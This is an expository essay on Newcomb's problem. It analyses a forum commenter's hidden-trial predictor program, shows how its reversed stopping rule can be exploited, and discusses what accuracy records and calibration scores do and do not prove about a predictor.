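# Calibrating a predictor of human choices on hidden trial games

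## What is a hidden trial game, and why would a predictor need one?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if it predicts one-boxing. The player does not know the forecast.

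A hidden trial game is a practice round of this game that the player cannot tell apart from the round that counts. It gives a predictor data to learn from. Most writers on Newcomb's problem take the predictor's skill for granted and argue about what the player should do. Hidden trials come from an attempt to build the predictor, which raises the more practical question of whether anyone can reliably predict the choice of a person who knows it is being predicted.

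The problem goes back to William Newcomb, who stated it in 1960 and never published it. Gregory Benford, who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls in Wolpert and Benford (2010), *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, that Newcomb himself would have taken the one box, seeing no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who discussed the problem in print in 1969, found that almost everyone thought the answer obvious and that people split almost evenly over what it was. These are the player's winnings:

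| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two boxes or one

The case for two boxes rests on causal reasoning, which means judging an act by its effects. Nothing the player does now can move money into or out of the opaque box. If the chance that it is full is r, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × r on average, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever r is. The table shows the same result without probabilities, because the lower figure in each column is $1,000 higher than the upper one. Two-boxing therefore does better in every possible state of the world, which game theorists call dominance, and on this reasoning the player should take both boxes.

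In evidential reasoning, one judges an act by what one should expect to find given that one has chosen it, and this favours taking one box. Let a be the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, given that the player one-boxes, and let b be the probability that it expected two-boxing, given that the player two-boxes. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × a. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 plus $1,000,000 × (1 − b), since a two-boxer finds the million only when the predictor was wrong. One-boxing is therefore worth more when a + b is greater than 1.001. If the predictor is equally accurate with both kinds of player, its accuracy only has to exceed 50.05%. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth $101,000.

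One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. In the dialogue *Newcomb University*, Elga mocks the two-boxer's position by imagining electrical outlets that shock only experts in shock avoidance and leave children and animals unharmed. The philosopher James Joyce has a careful answer, which Yudkowsky (2008) quotes at length in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* before rejecting it. Joyce imagines Rachel, a two-boxer who knows that she is the type to take the money and that the predictor knows it too. She expects the opaque box to be empty, so she takes the $1,000, which is the most she can get. Joyce argues that she may well wish she were the other type, but this is a wish for the options that type has, and it gives her no reason to leave $1,000 behind.

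Yudkowsky finds it odd to claim to be more rational than someone while envying only that person's choice. He and Joyce can both accept that one-boxers end up richer, but they disagree about whether that fact bears on what to do once the boxes are on the table.

### What the story leaves out

Neither argument includes an explanation of how the predictor became reliable. Yudkowsky's predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Wolpert and Benford ask the reader to assume that the world is deterministic, that a perfectly accurate prediction algorithm therefore exists, and that the being who fills the boxes has it. Nozick required only high accuracy. Wolpert and Benford say he did so deliberately, to exclude the idea that the player's choice reaches back in time and fills the box. The player also has little basis for trusting the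 predictor. A player could look at Omega's record, but Yudkowsky does not explain what produced it or why it should hold for the next player.

How the predictor works matters to the arguments, even though a thought experiment may simply assume that it does work. Yudkowsky's case for taking one box depends on a predictor that responds to the choice a person will make, however the person arrives at it. He contrasts this with a being that rewards people born with a particular gene, whatever they choose. Carriers of the gene might get rich and might also tend to one-box, but a player without it would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000.

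Wolpert and Benford use probability theory to reach a related conclusion. They argue that the one-boxer treats the probability of the predictor's guess g given the player's choice y, P(g | y), as already fixed by the prediction algorithm, and then picks y. The two-boxer treats y and g as independent, so that P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g). Each recommendation follows from its own description of the game, and the two descriptions cannot both hold. On their view, the puzzle persists because nobody has specified how the guess and the choice depend on each other, and making the predictor more accurate does not help. But a two-boxer need not assume independence. Joyce's Rachel grants that her choice and the guess are correlated, and she takes both boxes anyway because her choice does not cause the guess. Wolpert and Benford are still right that the story leaves the dependence unspecified, and anyone who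 builds a predictor has to specify it.

Some philosophers have doubted that the fictional predictor adds anything important to Newcomb's problem. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, attributes to McKay and to Levi the view that the predictor gives the player too little extra information to reason with. Slezak disagrees, and holds that the strange link between a present choice and the settled contents of a box is the problem's defining feature and can be stated precisely. He also proposes an experiment that he considers easy to carry out. He intends it to deflate the problem, and he endorses Richard Jeffrey's comparison of Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, which shows no flaw at any one step but could not exist.

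### The proposal

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision theory, argued more optimistically that a working predictor needs practice, not superintelligence or perfect knowledge of the player. The commenter wrote a short computer program to illustrate this.

The program tells the player that it will run some trial games, and that the real game will follow without any announcement. The player then repeatedly chooses one box or two. During this calibration phase, the program counts the player's choices but makes no predictions and pays nothing out. Once the player has favoured one choice consistently enough, a stopping rule ends the trials, partly at random so that the player cannot work out in advance when the real game will start. The program then makes its single prediction, which is that the player will do what they have mostly done so far. It fills the opaque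 box accordingly and asks for a choice in the same words as before, but this choice determines the payout.

The commenter claimed an accuracy above 90% and thought any level was achievable. A player could still beat the program by two-boxing at exactly the right moment, but the commenter considered this very unlikely. Under the proposal, a player who doubts the predictor can also read or run the code to see why its forecast should come true.

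The commenter considered this an unmodified Newcomb's problem, though others may dispute that. Newcomb's story requires an accurate predictor but doesn't specify how it became accurate, so the commenter reasoned that a builder may add a preliminary stage to make it accurate. The commenter also insisted that this was not a repeated Newcomb game. In a repeated game, the predictor commits to a prediction every round and the player sees the result, so the player can learn how it guesses and exploit that. Here the predictor makes one prediction, for one game, and the player sees no winnings until the end.

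Other imagined predictors also rely on a trial run. One lets the player choose, erases the memory with a drug, and then presents the boxes again. Another runs a copy of the player inside a computer and lets the copy believe that its choice is the real one. Both predict the choice by watching the player, or something very like the player, make the same decision without knowing that it is a trial. Both also require technology that nobody has. The main attraction of hidden trials is that they replace the drug and the copy with ordinary concealment.

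### Why the trials must be hidden

The commenter wanted the trials disguised because players who know they are in a trial will not behave as they would in the real game. Suppose the program announced twenty trials followed by the real game. A player who wanted $1,001,000 would lose nothing by taking one box in every trial, and would then take both boxes in the real game. The program would therefore mispredict the players who understood the rules. Players with no such plan could also mislead it by trying each option to see what happens, or by answering carelessly because nothing depended on their choice.

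For the same reason, the program cannot announce the real game either. A player who hears that this round counts can infer that the earlier ones did not, and can drop any habit they showed in those rounds.

A player can act only on the information available. If a trial and the real game look the same, and the player has the same reasons to think either is the real one, the player cannot follow a plan such as "one box in trials, two boxes for money". The probability of one-boxing, given what the player can see, must therefore be the same in both.

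Disguising the trials stops the player from treating them differently from real games, but it doesn't make the player consistent. The method also needs the player to have a stable habit that lasts through the real game. Someone who tosses a fair coin before every choice behaves the same way in trials and in the real game, but no amount of practice will let a predictor do better than half right with that person. Someone else may take one box for fifteen rounds, then reconsider and switch permanently to taking both.

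### Two meanings of calibration

The commenter called the trial stage "calibration", meaning that the trials adjust the predictor to a particular player, as a technician adjusts a set of scales using known weights. In the study of forecasting, a forecaster is instead called calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur.

A predictor can have either property without the other. The program in the proposal goes through a calibration phase, then outputs "one box" or "two boxes" without a probability that could be compared with a frequency. Conversely, if 70% of a population one-boxes, a forecaster who gives everyone a 70% chance of one-boxing matches the frequencies without having to study anybody. These forecasts are also useless for running Newcomb's game. Anyone who filled the boxes according to the likelier outcome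 would put the million in every time, so a would be 1 and b would be 0. Their sum is less than 1.001, so even an evidential reasoner who knew this would take both boxes.

### What the player knows

A player may know that a predictor exists, how good its record is, and what it has predicted this time. These kinds of knowledge have very different effects on the player's choice, though people tend to treat them all as "knowing about the prediction".

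A player who doesn't know there is a predictor has no reason not to take both boxes. Learning about the predictor creates the dilemma, and the predictor's record determines how strong it is. The record determines which choice is best under evidential reasoning, because a and b come from it. Under causal reasoning, it changes what the player should expect to find in the opaque box, but the advice is still to take both.

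The dilemma disappears if the player knows the prediction. A player who learns that the opaque box is full can have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and one who learns that it is empty can have nothing or $1,000. The choice no longer gives the player any evidence about the contents, so evidential reasoning now recommends taking both boxes too. The player can also deliberately prove the predictor wrong, by taking both boxes when the million is there or by giving up $1,000 and taking only the empty box when it isn't. This is why Wolpert and Benford specify that the player does not know the prediction, and why any real version of the game needs a prediction that is fixed before the choice and hidden from the player until afterwards.

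The hidden-trial proposal does well on the first two counts, because the program announces itself and the player can inspect its code instead of a track record. It does less well at keeping the prediction secret. The program never displays its forecast, but it bases the forecast on the player's own choices, which the player remembers. A player who understands the rule and has taken one box in eighteen games out of twenty can work out that, if the next game is the real one, the million is already in the box. The only thing the player cannot work out is whether the next game is the real one. A player who found out that it was could take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

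## Does the program that proposed hidden trials do what it promises?

The program does what it promises for a player who makes the same choice every time. For other players, the program as the commenter posted it does nearly the opposite, because its stopping rule ends the trials when a player becomes inconsistent. A player who reads the code can use this to take both boxes and find the million in every run. The commenter's notes in the code show fairly clearly what the stopping rule should have been.

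### How the program runs

The commenter wrote the program in Python, a common programming language. A session goes like this:

1. The player reads a message announcing at least five trial games and then a real one, with no warning of the change.
2. The program draws a random number of games between 5 and 25 and keeps it hidden.
3. It draws a random target for the player's consistency, between 89% and 99%, and hides that too.
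4. It asks the player for one box or two and adds the answer to its count.
5. It divides the count for the player's commoner choice by the number of games so far, and displays the result as the "current accuracy".
6. It compares this share with the target and starts, shortens or cancels a countdown. A new countdown begins at a random value between 1 and 6.
7. It goes back to step 4, unless the number of games has reached the number from step 2 or a running countdown stands below 2.
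8. It makes its only prediction, which is one-boxing if the player has one-boxed more often than two-boxed. Otherwise it predicts two-boxing, so a tie counts as two-boxing.
9. It asks for one more choice and displays the winnings.

The program does conceal the actual game, at least on the screen. The prompt never changes, and the program displays the share after the last trial just as it does after the others. The commenter left in a line announcing the actual game but disabled it.

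The sure sum is $100 rather than the usual $1,000 used in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, so a player who takes both boxes gets either $100 or $1,000,100. Causal reasoning still favours both boxes, and evidential reasoning favours one when a + b exceeds 1.0001. The commenter was relaxed about cheats, asking how much effort anyone would put into outguessing the predictor for an extra $100.

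### The "current accuracy" figure

The displayed figure has nothing to do with accuracy. If the player has one-boxed n₁ times and two-boxed n₂ times, the program displays

max(n₁, n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

as a percentage, rounded down. After one game the figure is always 100%, whichever choice the player made. It can never fall below 50%, because one of the two choices must make up at least half of the total. The program has made no predictions at this stage, so there is nothing yet that could be accurate or inaccurate.

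The figure also makes the predictor look better than it is. No predictor can expect to be right about the coin-tosser more than half the time, but after ten games the coin-tosser's more common choice will make up about 62% of the total on average, because ten tosses usually split unevenly.

A proper test would make the program predict each trial game from the earlier ones, then count the correct predictions. Suppose a player alternates, starting with one-boxing. Before game 1 the counts are tied, so the majority rule predicts two-boxing and is wrong. Before game 2 one-boxing leads 1 to 0, so the rule predicts one-boxing and is wrong again. Before game 3 the counts are tied again, and the pattern repeats. The rule gets every game wrong, while the screen displays figures between 50% and 100%.

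The commenter's claim of more than 90% accuracy has the same weakness. The 90% is a setting in the code for how consistent the player should be. The commenter did not report how many real predictions came true.

### The reversed test

The archived copy of the program has lost its indentation, which Python uses to mark the lines that belong inside a loop or a condition. A reader has to restore it before the program will run. Only one arrangement gives every line a purpose, and the steps above follow it. The lost indentation can't explain the fault in the stopping rule, though, because the instruction that shortens the countdown comes directly under the test for a share below the target. It belongs to that test however one indents the rest.

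The commenter's notes describe a different program:

| | Commenter's notes | Posted code |
|---|---|---|
| Random number from 5 to 25 | Minimum number of trials | Maximum number of trials |
| Target share | 90% or better | 89% to 99%, below 90% in one run out of ten |
| Countdown runs while | The share stays at or above the target | The share stays below the target |
| Trials end because | The player has been consistent for long enough | The player has been inconsistent for long enough, or the maximum has come up |

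The program has two errors. The comparison that controls the countdown is reversed, and the loop continues only while the number of games is under the random limit *and* the countdown has not finished. The trials can therefore stop when either the limit is reached or the countdown finishes. To enforce a minimum, the loop would have to continue until both had happened.

For the alternating player, the trials can end after two games instead of the five promised in the opening message. After game 2 the record is 1 to 1 and the share is 50%, so a countdown starts. One time in five it starts below 2, and the trials end immediately. They end after game 6 at the latest. At each possible stopping point, the majority rule predicts the opposite of what the player does next. The player doesn't profit much from this, because three times in five they take one box and find it empty.

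### A steady one-boxer

If a player one-boxes in every game, the share stays at 100%. The target never exceeds 99%, so the countdown never starts, and only the random limit can end the trials.

That limit is 5 plus a random number between 0 and 20. The program compares it with a whole number of games, so a player with a limit of 5.3 finishes game 6 and one with a limit of 24.8 finishes game 25. The steady one-boxer therefore plays between 6 and 25 trials, with each number equally likely and an average of 15.5. (A draw of exactly zero would allow only five, but this almost never happens.) The program then predicts one-boxing, fills the box, and pays out $1,000,000 if the player one-boxes again.

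A steady two-boxer has the same experience and leaves with $100. In both cases the program behaves as described, which may be why the fault went unnoticed. Anyone who tested it by making the same choice every time would have seen a perfect "accuracy" figure, an unpredictable number of trials and a correct prediction.

### One box six times, then both

The result is very different for a player who one-boxes in the first six games and two-boxes from game 7 on. The trials cannot end before game 6, because the limit is above 5 and the share has been 100%. If the limit falls between 5 and 6, they end after game 6 with a record of 6 to 0. The program then predicts one-boxing for game 7, the real game, and the player takes both boxes.

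In the other nineteen runs out of twenty, game 7 is a trial. It brings the share down to 6/7, or 85.7%, which is below even the lowest possible target, so the countdown starts. If the countdown starts below 2, the trials end at once. Otherwise, it drops by 1 after each further game, because every two-boxing lowers the share further. The table shows the longest case, with a countdown that starts at 5.5 and a random limit too high to matter.

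| Game | Choice | One-boxed to two-boxed | Figure displayed | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | One box | 6 to 0 after game 6 | 100% | Not running |
| 7 | Both | 6 to 1 | 85% | 5.5 |
| 8 | Both | 6 to 2 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 9 | Both | 6 to 3 | 66% | 3.5 |
| 10 | Both | 6 to 4 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 11 | Both | 6 to 5 | 54% | 1.5, so the trials end |
| 12 (real) | Both | | | |

Even here one-boxing leads by 6 to 5, so the program predicts one-boxing and fills the box. The player takes both boxes and gets $1,000,100. If the trials end earlier, the lead is bigger, so the program predicts one-boxing in every run and is always wrong. The player doesn't wait long, since the trials last fewer than nine games on average.

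Six is the only number of one-boxings that guarantees this result. In 16% of runs, a player who switches after five reaches game 10 with a record of 5 to 5, which the program treats as two-boxing, and gets only $100. A player who switches after seven is still one-boxing at game 7 and misses the extra $100 if that game is the real one.

A player only needs to count to six to beat the code as posted. The commenter had invited players to read the code and thought that only something like a supernatural being could beat it other than by luck. The player doesn't need to know which game is real, because the plan works for every game on which the trials could end.

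The program's accuracy therefore depends on who is playing. It is always right about steady players and always wrong about players who follow this plan, whatever the consistency target.

### The rule the commenter probably meant

Based on the notes, the program appears to use a three-part stopping rule before it predicts. The player first completes a random minimum number of trials. The trials then continue until the player's more common choice reaches the target share and stays there for another one to five games.

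A note explaining that the target stays below 100% to avoid an infinite loop also supports this reading. With a 100% target, a player who slipped once under the intended rule could never get back to a share of 100% and would stay in the trials forever. The same slip would help end the trials under the posted rule.

The commenter also said that a player who two-boxes even once must then one-box for a very long time before the program treats them as a one-boxer again. This is correct for the intended rule. A player who two-boxes once in n games has a one-boxing share of (n − 1)/n, so they need at least 10 games in total to meet the lowest targets and 100 to meet a target of 99%. In the posted code, however, if the player two-boxes in game 4, the trials end by game 8 at the latest, even if the player one-boxes in every later game.

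Reversing the comparison would not be enough to fix the program, because a steady player would then start the countdown in game 1 and reach the real game after at most five trials. If the programmer also turned the 5-to-25 limit into a minimum, by changing "and" to "or" in the loop, the countdown would run out before the minimum had passed, and a steady player would never reach the real game. The program has to delay the countdown until the minimum number of games is complete.

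With that done, the program would handle the six-then-switch player properly. The share would fall to 50% at game 12, with the record at 6 to 6, and then climb again as two-boxing became the more common choice. Two-boxing would take at least 55 games to reach the lowest targets and at least 600 to reach the highest. A few games later, the program would correctly predict two-boxing. A steady player would see little change, with 7 to 30 trials instead of 6 to 25.

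The alternating player would never get out of the trials, and a coin-tosser would very rarely do so. This protects the predictor's record by excluding the hard cases. A commenter under *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* proposed something similar for a human predictor, betting that a good psychologist could be right more than 90% of the time after long interviews, if allowed to leave out the people they were unsure about. The intended rule would also leave people out, but by keeping them at the keyboard until they gave up. A builder could at least tell these players that the program would not make a prediction for them.

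### The late switch

No stopping rule of this kind can guard against a player who one-boxes in every trial and then two-boxes in the real game, but under the intended rule this would be hard to do on purpose. If the program draws its random numbers evenly, no particular game has more than a one-in-twenty chance of being the real one, and a player who switches too early must one-box for many more games to make up for it. So the commenter's claim that cheats would rarely succeed is reasonable for a player trying to time the switch under the intended rule, though it is false of the posted code.

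Another commenter raised a more basic objection. A true Omega has to reliably predict the player's current choice, so that the box is full if the player takes one box now and empty if the player takes both. The hidden trials make the program reliable only about habits, so that the box is full for habitual one-boxers and empty for habitual two-boxers. The program's author accepted the distinction and replied that the program had only the past to work with.

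The difference matters most if the program changes how people play. Its author expected players to become one-boxers in response, since that was the way to get the million. Suppose that 100 players reach the real game after steadily one-boxing in the hidden trials, and that five of them then take both boxes. The program has predicted one-boxing for everyone and is right about 95 of them, which is above the advertised 90%. But it is wrong about every player who two-boxed, so it is no more useful for running Newcomb's game than a rule that always predicts one-boxing.

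## What does a record of correct predictions prove?

As one commenter objected, the program predicts a player's habits, not the act of taking one box. But a player who has taken one box twenty times and now sees the visible money wants to know whether taking both would be any evidence that the opaque box is empty. Even a long record of correct predictions may not answer that question.

### The gap

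An evidential reasoner favours one box when a + b exceeds 1.001. Since a is P(full | one box) and 1 − b is P(full | two boxes), this is the same as requiring that

P(full | one box) − P(full | two boxes) > 0.001.

We call the left-hand side the gap. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 if the player's choice gives no information about what is in the box.

The bar of 0.001 is so low that almost any gap would clear it, but a percentage of correct predictions often doesn't show a gap.

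### Right about 70 players in 100

Suppose 100 people play, and 70 one-box while 30 two-box. A predictor that always predicts one-boxing is right 70% of the time. It fills the box for everybody, so its gap is 0, and the 30 two-boxers receive $1,001,000 each. Its 70% accuracy reflects the share of one-boxers in this population and gives no information about any individual in it.

Here are four predictors facing the same 100 people:

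| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects one-boxing | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Equally good with both, at 70% | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Equally good with both, at 60% | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Tosses a coin | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 0 |

The first two predictors are equally accurate, but with the second an evidential reasoner expects $700,000 from taking one box and $301,000 from taking two. The third is wrong more often than the first, but it still gives the reasoner a good argument for one-boxing, with an expected $600,000 from one box and $401,000 from two. Ranking predictors by overall accuracy would put the third below a rule that never looks at the player.

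Writers on Newcomb's problem often skip this step. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) takes a predictor that is correct 90% of the time and enters that figure in Richard Jeffrey's matrix of the probability of each state of the world given each act. This is legitimate if the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of player, but an overall accuracy of 90% does not establish that.

*The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem* calculates accuracy more carefully, for a related puzzle in which a prediction determines whether an apple is poisoned. It starts from four joint probabilities, one for each combination of choice and prediction, and computes accuracy separately for each choice. Because the four probabilities add up to 1, three independent facts are needed to determine them all. Overall accuracy and the share of one-boxers provide only two.

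The philosopher Isaac Levi made this a general complaint about Newcomb's problem. His paper *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) argued that the predictor's reliability does not determine the conditional probabilities the player needs. For example, if the predictor is 70% accurate and 70% of players take one box, the gap between one-boxers and two-boxers in the probability of having been predicted to take one box can be anything from 0 to 0.57.

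A player needs to know the probability of each prediction given the choice. Learning how often each kind of forecast comes true does not help, because that gives the probability of the choice given the prediction. Imagine a predictor that is right nine times in ten, whichever choice it predicts. It expects one-boxing from 100,000 players, of whom 90,000 one-box and 10,000 take both boxes. It expects two-boxing from just ten, of whom nine take both. Of the 10,009 two-boxers, all but nine find the million. Their chance of finding it is only about 0.0009 lower than the one-boxers', so even an evidential reasoner expects about $112 more from taking both boxes.

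Comparing the predictor's accuracy with the share of players who make the more common choice partly solves the problem. If that share is q and the predictor is right with frequency A, then the gap between how often it predicts the more common choice for players who make it and for players who don't is at least (A − q) ÷ (1 − q). At 90% accuracy with 70% one-boxers, this minimum is 0.67, so the predictor must be picking up something about individuals. If 90% of players one-box, the minimum at the same accuracy is 0, and always predicting one-boxing could produce the same record.

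### Whose record?

Nozick's original paper, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), gives the player two kinds of evidence. The predictor has often predicted the player's choices in other situations and, as far as the player knows, has never been wrong. It has also often predicted what other people, many of them similar to the player, would choose in this situation. Hidden trials would add a record of the player facing what looks like this choice, which neither kind of evidence includes.

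A predictor's record with other people depends heavily on who those people were. The commenter who raised the objection about habits gave the example of an impostor who convinces Yudkowsky that they are Omega. Yudkowsky has publicly said that he would one-box, so the impostor can skip the learning phase, fill the box and be right. Fifty games with declared one-boxers would produce a flawless record but no evidence about what happens to two-boxers. The impostor would be found out only when somebody grew suspicious and tried taking both boxes.

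A predictor can also improve its record by turning away the players it is unsure of. Suppose that 60 of 100 people always one-box, 10 always two-box, and 30 are waverers who are equally likely to do either. A predictor that recognises all three groups would be right about 85 of the 100 on average. If it declines to play with the waverers, it gets all 70 of the rest right. This is honest if the predictor discloses it, but the perfect record is a reliable guide only for players who know that the predictor would accept them.

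In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid lets a tester use any rule to select the days on which to compare forecasts with outcomes, as long as the tester decides whether to include each day before knowing its outcome. A tester who decided afterwards could keep only the dry days and make a well-calibrated forecaster seem to overpredict rain. By the same standard, a predictor may refuse a player before the player chooses, but it must not drop the game from its record after seeing the choice.

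### How many correct predictions are enough?

If a predictor's true accuracy is p and its predictions succeed or fail independently, it will get n out of n right with probability pⁿ. To be 95% confident that the accuracy exceeds p, a tester needs n large enough for pⁿ to fall to 5% or less. A single error raises the requirement considerably:

| Accuracy to exceed | Predictions needed with no errors | Predictions needed with one error |
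|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Yudkowsky's Omega was right on all 100 observed occasions, so its accuracy is above 97% at this level of confidence. In the posted version of the hidden-trial program, a steady one-boxer plays at most 25 trials, and 25 identical choices in a row support a lower limit of only 89% on the probability that the next choice will be the same. The shortest such session has six trials, which support a lower limit of 61%. The commenter's claim of more than 90% accuracy may well be true of steady players, but a single session is too short to establish it.

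To learn anything about the gap, the tester needs both one-boxers and two-boxers in the record. If a + b were no more than 1.001, the predictor would have at most a 1.6% chance of a flawless record on three one-boxers and three two-boxers. Six correct predictions, evenly divided, are therefore enough to give an evidential reasoner a case for one-boxing, whereas a thousand correct predictions of one-boxers alone are not, because a predictor that always fills the box would have the same record.

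All these figures are valid only if the next game comes from the same process as the games in the record. For a record of many people, this means that the next player resembles a random draw from the earlier ones. For a record of one person's trials, it means that the person has a fixed probability of one-boxing and that each choice is independent of the last. The second assumption is less likely to hold. A player who one-boxes six times and then switches for good has a perfect record after six games, but that record doesn't help predict the seventh. A tester also can't pool the two kinds of evidence by counting games, because 300 games with one player are 300 observations of that player but only one observation of players in general.

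### Stopping while the record looks good

The figures also hold only if the tester chose the number of games in advance. A predictor that guesses by tossing a coin has a 0.6% chance of being right at least 80% of the time over exactly 20 games. If the tester instead checks the score after every game from the fifth onwards, and stops as soon as it reaches 80% or after game 20 at the latest, the chance of recording a score of at least 80% rises to 20%. The predictor is no better and every game in the record is genuine, but the tester stopped when the score happened to be high.

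A tester who plays enough games and reports only selected ones can get almost any record. A predictor that is right 80% of the time has about a 0.15% chance of getting a given run of 29 games all correct. But a tester who keeps going until 29 predictions in a row are correct, and then reports only those, is certain to succeed eventually, after about 3,200 games on average.

The hidden-trial method ends the trials when the results look good, so the share of correct predictions at that point is a biased estimate of the program's later accuracy. Under the rule the commenter probably meant, the few players who choose by coin toss and still get out of the trials leave with a share of 89% or more, yet the program's prediction for their real game is right only half the time. The bias is worst for the least predictable players. The stopping rule can stay, but accuracy should be measured only on real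 games, over many players, with the number of players fixed beforehand.

### A calibrated forecast can be useless

A predictor that states probabilities gives a tester more information. Testers usually check first whether its forecasts are calibrated in the forecaster's sense, meaning that they match the observed frequencies. Dawid reports that experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated. He adds that a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated too.

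The weakness is easiest to see with an outcome that alternates. Foster and Hart (2023) use rain on every other day, and Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the subject, add a third forecaster to a similar example. In Newcomb's terms, let a player one-box in every odd-numbered game and two-box in every even-numbered one, and score three forecasts of one-boxing:

| Forecast in odd and even games | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
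|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Lower is better in every column. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0. It is the sum of the other two scores. The calibration score measures how far each stated probability is from the actual frequency of one-boxing in the games given that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among games with the same forecast.

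The forecaster who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The third forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but very useful, since a listener could learn to treat 90% as certainty. For this reason, *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) measures a forecaster's expertise by the refinement score. It also shows that refinement is harder to judge than calibration. A calibrated forecaster stays calibrated under every bounded scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. But one calibrated forecaster may have better refinement than another under the Brier score and worse refinement under another such rule, so the ranking can depend on what the forecasts are for.

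For Newcomb's game, refinement and the gap turn out to be nearly the same thing. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes a predictor that forms a probability ω of one-boxing and then tosses a weighted coin, filling the box with probability ω. Let p be the share of players who one-box, and suppose that the forecasts are calibrated, so that players given ω one-box with probability ω. Writing E for the average over players, the box is full for a fraction E(ω²) ÷ p of the one-boxers and a fraction (p − E(ω²)) ÷ (1 − p) of the two-boxers. Subtracting the second from the first gives

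gap = variance of ω ÷ p(1 − p) = 1 − refinement score ÷ p(1 − p).

A calibrated predictor gives an evidential reasoner grounds for one-boxing only to the extent that its forecasts differ between players. If everybody gets the same forecast, the variance is 0 and so is the gap. If half the players get 90% and half get 50%, p is 70% and the gap is 0.19, so one-boxing is worth about $757,000 and two-boxing about $568,000.

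For Hoang, the relevant variance is the player's own uncertainty about the forecast. He proves that if the player thinks the predictor knows no more about the coming decision than the player does, conditional expectation favours taking both boxes. It favours taking one box only if the predictor has much better data. This is a problem for hidden trials, because the program's only data are choices the player can remember making.

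### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

Calibration is a weak standard, but a forecaster cannot always meet it. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them as outcomes come in, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. He found this disturbing because such a forecaster has to dismiss the possibility of miscalibration however bad their record is, and he observed that no realistic forecaster would be that confident. He doubted that any set of starting beliefs could justify the confidence by being calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes.

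Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no forecaster can be guaranteed to be calibrated if the outcomes can depend on the forecasts. Theorists call whatever produces the outcomes Nature, even when it is a person. In Oakes's example, Nature sets the true chance of rain to x + ½ if the forecast x is at most ½, and to 1 − x if x is higher. After a forecast of 30% the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 80% it is 20%. No forecast equals the chance that follows it, so the frequencies never match the forecasts.

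The argument requires that the player can see or compute the forecast before the outcome. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, a player who knows its method and the history can compute the next forecast, even if it is sealed. Anyone who keeps count can do this with the program's majority rule.

### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster who randomises can produce calibrated forecasts on any sequence of outcomes. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature and shows that Nature can prevent calibration if the forecaster may not randomise, but not if randomising is allowed. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* points out that this holds even when the forecaster is predicting an opponent's behaviour.

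Their later survey gives a short proof. The forecaster chooses among the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and receives a penalty equal to the calibration score. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomising, the forecaster could compute the true chance of each outcome, round it to the nearest permitted value, and keep the penalty very small. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in a game where one side's loss is the other's gain and both sides may randomise. So some randomised way of forecasting keeps the expected penalty just as small when Nature announces nothing, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather or the player.

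Here the current forecast must stay hidden until the outcome is fixed. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the standard set-up, in which Nature, the player who chooses the outcome, can know the forecaster's method and all the earlier forecasts but not the current random draw. Gupta and Ramdas also prove that the calibration error of such methods cannot in general shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts. Halving the error takes four times as many games, so the guarantee is of little use to a predictor with 25 games.

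A calibrated record is compatible with complete ignorance, so a tester might make the test harder by checking the forecasts separately in odd and even games. This would expose the 50% forecaster in the alternating example. But the same forecaster would pass if the player two-boxed twice, one-boxed twice and repeated, because one-boxing would then make up half of the odd games and half of the even ones. The tester could also check the games that follow two two-boxings in a row. However, Foster and Vohra recount a theorem, which Vohra proved with Alvaro Sandroni and Rann Smorodinsky, that one randomised forecasting scheme can pass every check on an infinite list, even a list of all the checks that a computer could carry out.

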